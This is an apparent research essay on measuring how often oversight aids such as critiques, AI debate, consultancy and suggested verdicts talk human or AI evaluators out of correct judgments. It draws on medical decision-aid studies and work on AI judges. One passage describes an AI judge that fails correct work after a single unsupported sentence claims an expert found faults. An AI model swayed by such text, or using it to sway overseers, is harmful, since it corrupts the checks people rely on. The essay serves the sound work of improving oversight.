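# Measuring how often oversight aids talk evaluators out of correct judgments

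## What does it mean to be talked out of a correct judgment?

An evaluator is a person or AI model that decides whether an AI system's work, such as a program, a medical answer or a proof, is correct. Evaluators increasingly work with an oversight aid, which is anything they see that is meant to help them judge, such as a list of alleged faults, a recommended verdict, or an argument between two AI models. These aids often raise the share of correct verdicts. But an evaluator who would have been right alone sometimes switches to a wrong answer after seeing the aid, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often this happens.

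### Why evaluators get help

Part of the trouble is the volume of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues review before they go in). Ten months later, the number had roughly doubled. About 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written, each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, so by that measure the thinner reviewing had not let more bad code through.

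Mathematicians faced a more abrupt version of this in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts at once, with full or partial solutions to 372 longstanding open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call this industrial pollution. The label is polemical, but their point about quantity doesn't depend on the proofs being bad, because human attention is finite and didn't grow with the number of manuscripts.

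Other output is hard to check even one piece at a time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid online raters to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6% of the sentences, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7%. The work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as databases and file systems, is even harder to check. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, consider it impossible to grade this work by hand at the scale on which companies now run agents, and other AI models increasingly grade it. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define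 as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans.

### What the help looks like

Suppose the evaluator must decide whether an AI-written patch fixes a bug. The lightest help is retrieved evidence, such as documentation, search results or a test log, with no opinion attached. A suggested verdict adds a conclusion ("the patch is correct"), often with an explanation and a confidence figure. Jain and colleagues built ten versions of their assistant by adding and removing these layers. A critique is a list of faults a model or a person claims to have found in the work. Critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but AI critics also make problems up, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes of earlier experiments.

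Consultancy and debate come from the scalable oversight literature, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines both concisely. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a baseline, a single AI model argues for one answer and responds to the evaluator's questions. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so an evaluator who always agrees with it does no better than chance. In open consultancy, the model picks its own side. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used that version to find out what happens when people see a model's real answer. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue before the evaluator, usually for opposing answers. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

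The evaluator may also be swayed by a note from an earlier reviewer. Brown and colleagues had an AI judge check a database migration. The judge queried the new database, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and passed the work. The researchers then reran the judge with one added sentence, which claimed that a domain expert had already found some requirements unmet. The judge confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the work. This is a very clear case of being talked out of a correct judgment, because the added sentence contained no evidence.

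The aid is one part of an oversight protocol, which is the full procedure for reaching a verdict. The protocol also specifies who judges, when the judge gets help, and who can overturn whose verdict.

### Four outcomes

To tell whether an aid did harm, we need two verdicts on each case. One is the unaided judgment, which the evaluator gives, or would give, without the aid. The other is the verdict the evaluator gives with it. Carro and colleagues, for instance, asked each judge to choose between two statements, showed the judge a debate, and asked again. Each verdict is either right or wrong, so there are four possible combinations.

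| | Right with the aid | Wrong with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | Preserved judgment (*p*) | Harmful flip (*h*) |
| **Wrong without it** | Helpful flip (*g*) | Uncorrected error (*u*) |

The table covers only verdicts, not the reasons for them. On a question with two possible answers, a lucky guess goes in the top row along with a carefully reasoned answer, and abandoning either one counts as a harmful flip.

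Let the letters stand for numbers of cases, *N* in all. Unaided accuracy is (*p* + *h*)/*N*, because the evaluator starts out right in the whole of the top row. Aided accuracy is (*p* + *g*)/*N*, the whole of the left column. The net gain is aided accuracy minus unaided accuracy:

(*p* + *g*)/*N* − (*p* + *h*)/*N* = (*g* − *h*)/*N*

The preserved judgments cancel, so the net gain equals the share of all cases that are helpful flips minus the share that are harmful flips. The net gain alone therefore doesn't show how common either kind of flip is.

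Two aids can improve accuracy equally even if one talks the evaluator out of many more correct judgments. Suppose an evaluator working alone is right on 70 of 100 cases. With aid A, the evaluator corrects 12 mistakes and abandons 2 correct verdicts. With aid B, the evaluator corrects 24 mistakes and abandons 14 correct verdicts. The evaluator is right on 80 cases with either aid.

| | Aid A | Aid B |
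|---|---|---|
| Preserved judgments | 68 | 56 |
| Harmful flips | 2 | 14 |
| Helpful flips | 12 | 24 |
| Uncorrected errors | 18 | 6 |
| Aided accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Net gain | 10 points | 10 points |
| Harmful flip rate | 2.9% | 20% |

The harmful flip rate is the number of harmful flips divided by the number of correct unaided judgments, here 2/70 for one aid and 14/70 for the other. Brown and colleagues use the term in the same sense. Reporting only that accuracy rose from 70% to 80% would not distinguish the two aids. The aided evaluator is still wrong on 20 cases, and anywhere from none to all of those could have been judged correctly without the aid, so the harmful flip rate could be anything from zero to 28.6%.

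The two aids also have equal net gains only because of this evaluator's starting accuracy. If a better evaluator, right on 90 cases out of 100, used them with the same flip rates, aid A (40% of mistakes corrected, 2.9% of correct verdicts lost) would raise accuracy to about 91%, while aid B (80% corrected, 20% lost) would lower it to 80%. A weak evaluator who starts at 50% should prefer B, which would raise accuracy to 80%, against about 69% with A. B leads to 80% whoever uses it, just as if evaluators simply copied an adviser who is right four times in five. Real flip rates surely shift with the evaluator's skill, since people who know more should give way less, so these figures are not forecasts. But the net gain measured on one group of evaluators is a poor guide to the next group's, because it depends on the group's starting accuracy as well as the two flip rates.

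*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after either a debate or a consultancy. Among participants who held mainstream views on the disease, accuracy rose 6.9 points with debate and fell 7.5 points with consultancy. The published percentages imply that helpful flips, from wrong to right, occurred at almost the same rate in both, in 36 of 232 debate sessions and 35 of 227 consultancy sessions. Harmful flips, from right to wrong, occurred in 20 debate sessions and 52 consultancy sessions, or about 13% and 36% of initially correct judgments. This difference accounts for essentially all of debate's advantage. The 36% needs some care, because these consultants argued for the wrong side about half the time, far more often than an assistant that anyone would deploy.

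### Automation bias, and the errors nobody changes their mind about

Human-factors researchers have spent decades studying a closely related problem called automation bias, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. The term also appears in *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets human overseers stay aware of this tendency.

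Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied both with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. A doctor commits an error of commission by dropping a safe medicine because of a false alarm, and an error of omission by prescribing a harmful one because no alarm appeared. A critique of a patch can also lead to an error of omission if it lists three faults and the evaluator checks only those, missing a fourth.

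A before-and-after count of how often evaluators abandon a correct verdict after seeing bad advice captures errors of commission well. It mostly misses errors of omission, where the evaluator never checks the work, because anyone who has already committed to an answer has already checked. It also mostly misses the effect of advice that arrives before the evaluator has formed a view. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes tedious questions that a careful person can get right alone, but on which an AI suggestion, even a wrong one, seems to lead people to skip the careful work. These people never change their minds, so only a comparison with people who had no aid can reveal the correct judgment they would have reached.

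In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared aided and unaided performance among 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events needing a response, and half had only the gauges and the map. Over 100 events, the aided group responded correctly 88.7% of the time and the unaided group 83.7%. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, the unaided group got 97% right and the aided group 65%. (The report also gives the aided group's average number of misses as 2.44 out of six, which implies about 59% right.) Participants also made commission errors. The aid gave six false instructions, and they followed about four of them on average, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

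### Doing better than either alone

The net gain compares the aided evaluator with the same evaluator alone. It doesn't include a comparison with the AI alone, which could perhaps have given the verdict without any evaluator. Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the team's loss, a measure of its errors, must be strictly lower than both the human's loss and the AI's loss. In the invented example, the evaluator's score rises ten points to 80% with either aid. This is complementarity if the AI alone scores 75%, but not if it scores 85%, because the AI would then do better without the evaluator.

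Complementarity requires the human to be right where the AI is wrong, and a persuasive aid puts those judgments at risk. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that AI explanations raised team performance when the AI was right but lowered accuracy when it was wrong, leaving very little net improvement. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a sharper split in one set-up. The AI broke each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, and human raters reviewed those answers and supplied the rest. The accuracy of three-rater panels rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions the AI got wrong when it worked alone. If the human check is meant to catch the AI's mistakes, the panels with AI help did this worse despite their higher overall accuracy. Shi and colleagues caution that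 these are comparisons between conditions and do not establish that the help caused the change.

The thesis to test is that anyone who evaluates an oversight aid should report harmful flips separately from the net gain. Real decision aids do overturn correct judgments while raising average accuracy. Final accuracy would be enough to choose an aid, without the four cells, if every error were equally harmful and the aid were always used by the same evaluators on the same mix of cases. Those are strong assumptions. Approving a dangerous patch, for example, is seldom as harmful as rejecting a sound one. Even when harmful flips are reported separately, a rate of 20% might sometimes be acceptable in exchange for the aid's benefits.

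## How many correct judgments do decision aids overturn while raising accuracy?

Since the 1990s, researchers in medical informatics, the study of computing in health care, have counted how often people flip from wrong answers to right ones and from right to wrong. In a typical experiment, a clinician answers a question, consults a computer and answers again. The clinicians aren't checking an AI system's work, but the experiments record answers to the same question with and without aid, and often provide the raw counts needed to calculate a harmful flip rate. Accuracy rose in all six experiments that allow at least a rough calculation, but participants changed 8% to 28% of their initially correct answers to incorrect ones.

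### Positive and negative consultations

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested two diagnostic programs, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference (QMR), on 216 people at three American academic medical centres, divided equally among faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Each participant received nine of 36 difficult real cases and wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses for each. They then typed the patient's findings into one of the programs and wrote a second list after seeing the program's own ranked list of diseases.

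The researchers counted a list as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on it. They called a case a positive consultation if the right diagnosis was on the second list but not the first, and a negative consultation if it was on the first but not the second. Papers on clinical decision aids still use these older names for helpful and harmful flips. This definition of a loss is fairly demanding, because the participant must have listed the right diagnosis and then dropped it altogether. A diagnosis that fell from first place to fifth doesn't count.

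One participant's data went missing, leaving 215 participants with nine cases each, or 1,935 cases. The right diagnosis was on 764 of the first lists (39.5%) and 879 of the second (45.4%). Participants added the right diagnosis in 232 cases (positive consultations) and dropped it in 117 (negative consultations), so they lost about one for every two they gained. The difference of 115 cases is the net gain of 5.9 points.

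Friedman and colleagues report that negative consultations, in which people dropped a correct diagnosis after using the aid, made up 6.0% of all cases. But that total includes the roughly 60% of cases in which people did not have the correct diagnosis to begin with. Of the 764 cases in which they did, they dropped it in 117, a harmful flip rate of about 15%.

Students gained more from the programs than residents or faculty did. Scores for diagnostic quality improved about twice as much with QMR as with ILIAD, though ILIAD covered more diseases (920 versus 623).

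### Telling good advice from bad

Friedman's participants got whatever list the program produced from the findings they had typed in, so the counts don't show how often the advice was wrong. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), set in advance how often the advice would be wrong. Twenty-six British general practitioners (GPs) each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients on a simulator. After each prescription, the simulator displayed advice, and the GP could change the answer. The advice was right in 364 of the 520 cases (70%) and wrong in the other 156.

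The GPs were right in 262 cases before the advice (50.4%) and in 303 after it (58.3%). They changed 68 wrong judgments to right ones (13.1% of all cases) and 27 right judgments to wrong ones (5.2%). The harmful flip rate is 27 of the 262 initially right judgments, or 10.3%.

Because Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, the counts can be used to estimate roughly how well the GPs told good advice from bad. GPs started out right about half the time, so wrong advice should have reached a GP who was already right in about 79 cases. In 27 of those (34%), the GP switched to the wrong answer. Correct advice should have reached a GP who was wrong in about 181 cases, and in 68 of those (38%), the GP switched to the correct answer. The GPs therefore seem to have followed bad advice almost as readily as good. Goddard draws a similar conclusion from the mix of flips: 28% were harmful, close to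 the 30% one would expect if GPs could not tell good advice from bad, since 30% of the advice was wrong. If that's right, accuracy rose mainly because the advice was right more often than the GPs were.

I would be an odd reader of this thesis who put much weight on the decimals, though.

A mailing company emailed 3,005 GPs on Goddard's behalf, and even with personal contacts only 26 people finished. GPs wrote their prescriptions as free text, and Goddard's marking of the first answer partly depended on the second. If a GP left out the dose at first, Goddard marked that answer right if the GP then adopted a wrong dose from the advice, and wrong if the GP then adopted the correct one. This rule increases the counts of both right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes.

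### Looking up the answer

The published counts give little sign that a literature search overturns fewer correct judgments than a program that names a disease or a drug, even though a search supplies evidence and leaves the decision to the person searching.

McKibbon and Fridsma (2006), in *Effectiveness of Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources*, visited primary care physicians in their offices for an hour each. Each physician answered 23 multiple-choice questions, then chose two to look up in any sources they liked, thinking aloud as they searched. Of the 46 answers they looked up, 18 were right beforehand and 19 afterwards, because the physicians corrected six wrong answers and abandoned five right ones. The five abandoned answers were 11% of all 46, but 28% of the 18 that were initially right. The 28% rate is the highest among these experiments and also the least certain,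 since one answer more or fewer would change it by almost six percentage points.

A later experiment had ten times as many searches. McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013), in *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, asked 111 primary care physicians 14 yes/no questions about treatments. One was whether patients with asthma should double their usual dose of inhaled steroids as a first step when an attack comes on, and the correct answer was no. The researchers took the correct answers from recent systematic reviews. They then had each physician search PubMed, the main database of medical papers, on two questions the physician had got right and two the physician had got wrong, without saying which were which.

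Across 440 searches, the number of right answers rose from 222 to 265. The physicians changed 84 wrong answers to right ones and 41 right answers to wrong ones, losing 18.5% of the answers they had initially got right. Half of the searches used a filter that favours well-designed studies. The filter made no detectable difference, with 20 right answers lost when it was used and 21 when it wasn't. McKibbon and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments by Hersh and colleagues, in which 4.5% and 10.5% of all answers went from right to wrong after Medline searches.

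Accuracy rose much more in *Do online information retrieval systems help experienced clinicians answer clinical questions?* (Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling, 2005), which tested 75 doctors and senior nurses on eight clinical scenarios each. With an online library, they went from 29% to 50% correct across 600 answers. The abstract reports that 33% of answers went from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong. These figures can't all describe the same set of answers, because those changes would have raised accuracy by 26 points, not 21. McKibbon and colleagues give the starting accuracy as 27% of 557 answers, so the percentages for changed answers may leave out some of the 600. With either starting figure, the clinicians changed roughly a quarter of their initially correct answers to wrong ones.

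Searching the library also narrowed the gap in accuracy between the professions. Family practitioners started with 41% of answers right, hospital doctors with 35% and nurse consultants with 17%, but after the search there was no significant difference between them. Family practitioners had the largest share of correct answers that the search could overturn, since nurse consultants started with the most room to improve.

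Members of the public lost a smaller share of their correct answers. In *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* (2008), people answered health questions before and after searching the web, and accuracy over 928 answers rose from 61.2% to 82.0%. After searching, they corrected 237 answers and abandoned 44 correct ones, which is 7.7% of the 568 that were right at the start.

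### A smaller average error, but more harmful flips than helpful ones

Helpful flips outnumbered harmful ones in all of these experiments. They did not in a 2026 study of an AI image-analysis system, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues), even though the experts' estimates improved on average. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they did half of the images against a ten-second countdown. With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

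To count flips, the researchers used a threshold of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing, and called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side. Twenty-nine of these switches made a wrong estimate correct (positive consultations), and 38 made a correct estimate wrong (negative consultations).

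The two results don't contradict each other. An expert who lowers an estimate from 80% to a true value of 60% greatly reduces the average error without changing whether the sample qualifies for the test. An expert who goes from 23% to 27% when the truth is 20% adds only four points of error, but the sample now wrongly qualifies. Still, most of the harm can't have come from such small errors, because the average error across the 38 negative consultations was 23.6 points. In an earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) calculated that the experts in these cases had moved, on average, about 62% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each), but the resulting errors averaged 27.8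 points with it and 19.4 without.

Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is 38 of the 560 aided estimates. The harmful flip rate would instead divide the 38 by the number of unaided estimates that were on the correct side of the 25% threshold. They don't give that number. The rate would be 6.8% if every unaided estimate had been correct and higher otherwise, for example 8.5% if 80% had been. Negative consultations outnumbered positive ones by nine, but this doesn't prove that the experts got worse at applying the threshold, because the researchers counted only the 67 changes that agreed with the AI and left out any that crossed the threshold in the other direction.

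### The counts side by side

The percentages in brackets are shares of all cases.

| Experiment | Aid | Cases | Accuracy before and after | Net gain | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Harmful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Diagnostic programs | 1,935 | 39.5% → 45.4% | 5.9 points | 232 (12.0%) | 117 (6.0%) | 15.3% |
| Westbrook and colleagues | Online library | 600 | 29% → 50% | 21 points | (33%) | (7%) | about 25% |
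| McKibbon and Fridsma | Physician's own sources | 46 | 39.1% → 41.3% | 2.2 points | 6 (13.0%) | 5 (10.9%) | 27.8% |
| *Impact of Web Searching* | Web search | 928 | 61.2% → 82.0% | 20.8 points | 237 (25.5%) | 44 (4.7%) | 7.7% |
| Goddard | Prescribing advice, 70% correct | 520 | 50.4% → 58.3% | 7.9 points | 68 (13.1%) | 27 (5.2%) | 10.3% |
| McKibbon and colleagues | PubMed search | 440 | 50.5% → 60.2% | 9.8 points | 84 (19.1%) | 41 (9.3%) | 18.5% |
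| Rosbach and colleagues | AI image analysis | 560 | Not reported | −1.6 points, counting only flips towards the AI | 29 (5.2%) | 38 (6.8%) | At least 6.8% |

Experiments with similar net gains had different harmful flip rates. Web search and the online library both raised accuracy by about 21 points, but library users lost correct answers at roughly three times the rate of web search users. The GPs with prescribing advice and the physicians with PubMed are a better comparison, because both groups started at about 50% accuracy. Their net gains differed by only two points, but the PubMed users lost 18.5% of their correct answers and the GPs lost 10.3%. The PubMed users offset this by correcting 39% of their mistakes, compared with 26% for the GPs.

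### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table doesn't establish that PubMed is more misleading than a prescribing adviser, partly because of the denominator, which has also affected the best-known summary of this research. For that systematic review, also a chapter of Goddard's thesis, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) screened almost 14,000 papers and kept 74 from medicine, aviation and other fields. Most of the 74 found that decision aids improved performance overall. The reviewers considered negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias, since a person who agrees with wrong advice may already have held the same wrong view. But only four studies with similar designs had counted them, often incidentally, and the rates ranged from 6% to 11%.

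Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the range of 6% to 11%. But these percentages are shares of all cases, and the two ends of the range come from experiments in which people were right only about 39% of the time before using the aid. As a share of correct unaided judgments, Friedman's 6% becomes 15%, and McKibbon and Fridsma's 11% becomes 28%. A reader who takes "6% to 11%" as the chance that an aid will overturn a correct judgment will therefore underestimate that chance by more than half.

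The review also pooled four experiments in which some clinicians saw wrong advice and others saw none. Three were about reading electrocardiograms and one was about spotting errors in medication orders. Clinicians with the wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), and clinicians without it did so in 172 of 407 (42%). The reviewers estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Since the error rate was 42% even without the advice, most of the clinicians who agreed with the wrong advice would probably have made the same mistake anyway.

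The net gains also depend on starting accuracy. McKibbon and colleagues set starting accuracy at about 50% by choosing which questions each physician would search, but across all 14 questions it was 62.3%. If the physicians had searched a random selection instead, and had still lost 18.5% of their right answers and corrected 38.5% of their wrong ones, accuracy would have risen from 62.3% to about 65%, a gain of three points instead of almost ten.

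The questions differ in format and difficulty. Friedman and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, whereas McKibbon and colleagues excluded questions that their test physicians found too hard or too easy. The PubMed experiment used yes/no questions, so some of its 41 harmful flips must have been lucky guesses that a physician gave up after reading something. A lucky guess is very unlikely when the physician has to name a rare disease.

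The quality of the aid is known precisely only in Goddard's experiment. Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With a search engine, quality depends partly on the user, who chooses the search terms and which papers to open. Experiments that plant wrong advice avoid this problem by controlling how often the aid errs, but that error rate may be very different from the one in ordinary use.

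Some people change their answers without any help. McKibbon and colleagues could measure this because their physicians answered all 14 questions twice but searched for only four. The physicians abandoned 6% of their correct answers (44 of about 750) on the questions they didn't search, compared with 18.5% on the questions they searched. If the same drift affected both sets, about a third of the harmful flips after a PubMed search would have happened anyway. Friedman, Goddard and Rosbach had no such comparison, and Rosbach's experts had two weeks during which their answers could drift.

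## How should overturned judgments be counted?

People sometimes change their answers without any help, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the aid was responsible. To count harmful flips, researchers need to know what the evaluator would have answered without the aid. They can ask the same person before and after seeing the aid, compare people who had the aid with people who didn't, or, when the evaluator is an AI model, run it again on the same item.

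### Asking the same person twice

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer before they saw the advice. Four showed the advice from the start, and some experiments used both designs. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calls the first design sequential and the second concurrent.

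With the sequential design, the researcher has both verdicts on every case, so they can fill in the four cells by counting and see which people and cases the harmful flips came from. But people who have already committed to an answer may respond to advice differently from people who haven't.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven of them saw the AI's flags from the start. The other eight made their diagnoses first, then saw the flags and could revise. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. Their final diagnoses included 65% of the findings the AI had flagged, compared with 71% in the group that saw the flags from the start.

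These figures allow a rough estimate of how much influence a before-and-after count would miss. The AI flagged about 11% of the possible findings, or some 1,160 for the group of eight. Of the 70 revisions, 47 added a flagged finding, which raised the share of flagged findings these radiologists reported by about four percentage points. They must therefore have reported about 61% of the flagged findings before they saw any flags. If the other eleven would also have reported about 61% unaided, then seeing the flags from the start raised their share by about ten points, compared with four for the group of eight. The groups were small, and part of the gap may be chance.

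The effort people put into their first answer may also matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants were 18% less likely to switch when they spent twice as long on the first decision. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an experiment that requires a careful first answer will find fewer flips than the same aid would cause in a busy office.

Earlier AI advice can also influence a person's first answer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, before and after AI advice. One version of the AI was trained on too many dengue cases. After registering their analysis plan, the researchers noticed that advice on earlier patients could affect first answers on later ones. A participant who has repeatedly seen the AI diagnose dengue may start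 to guess dengue before the advice appears. If that guess is wrong, the AI has done harm, but the error appears in the before-and-after count as the participant's own mistake.

### Comparing separate groups

The alternative is to assign people at random to work with or without the aid. Nobody has to answer before seeing the aid, so the aided group works much as it would in practice, and the comparison includes people who skip checking because they have the aid. The difference between the groups estimates the aid's net gain, but it doesn't show how many correct judgments the aid overturned, because no evaluator gives a verdict both with and without it.

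This is a known problem with experiments in general. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a website where half the users shown the old design click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have gained a click from everyone who would not have clicked and lost one from everyone who would have. Both possibilities fit the data, however many users take part. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) makes the same point about subgroups, where an average effect still compares two averages and doesn't count the individuals who are worse off.

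The two averages do set limits. Harmful flips can't outnumber the cases that unaided evaluators get right, or the cases that aided evaluators get wrong. If accuracy falls, there must also be enough harmful flips to account for the fall. As a share of all cases, harmful flips therefore lie between

max(0, unaided accuracy − aided accuracy) and min(unaided accuracy, 1 − aided accuracy).

If evaluators are 75% accurate without the aid and 80% accurate with it, the aid may have overturned correct judgments in anywhere from 0 to 20% of all cases. In every hundred cases, it may have corrected 5 wrong judgments and overturned no correct ones, or corrected 25 and overturned 20. At the upper limit, evaluators would have lost more than a quarter of their correct judgments.

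Kallus proves that these are the tightest limits the data allow, but that splitting the cases by features known in advance can narrow them. Suppose three quarters of the cases are easy, and accuracy on them rises from 95% to 96.7%, while accuracy on the hard quarter rises from 15% to 30%. Overall accuracy still rises from 75% to 80%. Harmful flips can now make up at most 3.3% of the easy cases, the share that aided evaluators get wrong, and at most 15% of the hard cases, the share that unaided evaluators get right. This lowers the upper limit across all cases from 20% to 6.25%.

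Splitting the questions into groups can also raise the lower limit on harmful flips. In one set-up, Shi and colleagues showed raters a list of the AI's highest-ranked answers. Across all questions, panel accuracy was 62.5% without the list and 61.7% with it, so between 0.8% and 38.3% of panel verdicts could have been harmful flips. On the questions that the AI alone got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without the list and 20.6% with it. If the two conditions were otherwise alike, which Shi and colleagues don't claim, then at least 16.1% of the verdicts on these questions went from right to wrong, which is 44% of the verdicts that had been right.

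The limits meet when everyone in one of the groups gives the right answer, or everyone gives the wrong one. Experimenters can make use of this by choosing cases that unaided people almost never get wrong, so that nearly every mistake in the aided group is a harmful flip. Skitka's flight-simulator experiment comes close, with 97% correct responses without the aid and 65% with it on the events that the aid failed to announce. Harmful flips must therefore make up between 32% and 35% of those responses, even though no participant did the task both ways. (With the lower estimate of 59% for the aided group, the range is 38% to 41%.)

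Another way to fill the gap is to make an assumption about how people use the aid. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study an aid that requires an expert to choose from a shortlist of labels. They define counterfactual harm as the average share of cases that the expert would get right alone but wrong with the shortlist. They assume that shortening the list never leads an expert to miss a right answer that is still on it. Harmful flips then occur only when the expert was right alone and the shortlist omits the right answer, so researchers can count them from unaided answers before anyone uses the aid. They acknowledge that no experiment can verify this assumption. Experiments can check a weaker version, but it gives only a range for the harm.

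The assumption is plausible for a bare shortlist, but not for a debate or critique, where the main worry is that an argument will persuade the evaluator to reject a correct answer that is still available.

Random assignment of the AI's advice matters too. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, and let them choose whether to see an AI's verdict. Participants asked to see it for about 27% of the pairs. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, they did worse when they had asked than when they hadn't. The bad advice probably caused some of that difference, but people presumably asked about the pairs they found difficult, and might have got more of those wrong anyway.

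### Flips that happen without any aid

An AI judge has no memory of its previous run unless someone supplies it. Researchers can therefore get its verdicts on the same item with and without the aid, and neither run affects the other. The judge is not committed to a first answer, and both verdicts are available to compare. However, a model can give different verdicts on identical input.

Suppose a judge, human or AI, has a 90% chance of being right on each item and judges every item twice, independently and without an aid. The judge goes from right to wrong on 9% of items (0.9 × 0.1) and from wrong to right on another 9%. Accuracy stays at 90%, but the harmful flip rate, the share of initially right judgments that become wrong, is 10%. Another judge who is always right on 90% of items and always wrong on the rest has the same accuracy but never flips, so only repeated judgments can distinguish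 the two.

Real AI judges can be very noisy. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeat the identical comparison. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero, which reduces variation but doesn't eliminate it on hosted models. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the outcome (a win for one model, a win for the other, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. In one pair of runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled. Changes were much more common on close calls. The prompts have no answer key, so these changes can't be counted as harmful flips.

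Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, did have an answer key. They asked 32 AI models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the most common answer among 100 people. In a further test, they reordered the three options for a subset of the items and nearly all of the models. On one set of sentence pairs, models abandoned the reference answer 701 times (harmful flips). They also changed 823 wrong answers, 84.9% of them to the reference answer (about 699 helpful flips). A second set had 549 harmful flips and about 525 helpful ones.

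These models had received no advice or evidence, and the new order contained no information about which option was right. Li and colleagues can't say how many of the changes came from the new order and how many from ordinary variation between runs. The distinction hardly matters for counting harmful flips, because an aid that changes a prompt's wording or layout could produce both kinds of change even if its content had no influence.

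The obvious remedy is a control in which evaluators judge twice without the aid. The PubMed experiment had one for people. For AI judges, Yorke recommends repeating every version of the prompt, since some are much noisier than others. On a rerun, 21.2% of outcomes changed with the default prompt, but only 5.6% changed when the prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning. Between the two versions, 41.6% changed. Yorke subtracts the average of the two rerun figures, 13.4%, and attributes the remaining 28.2 points to the new instructions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also counts only changes beyond chance. After that correction, the median of five AI judges from 2026 still changed 9.7% of verdicts, averaged over twelve tests for bias.

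Subtracting the control's rate of harmful flips requires care, because a good aid can reduce random flips. Suppose an aid makes the 90% judge right 95% of the time on every item. The judge then goes from right to wrong on 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of items, compared with 9% in the control. A researcher without a control would report that the aid overturned one in twenty correct judgments, although it improved the judge's chances on every item. Subtracting the control rate gives an excess of −4.5 percentage points. Studies should publish the harmful flips with the aid and in the control, not just the difference.

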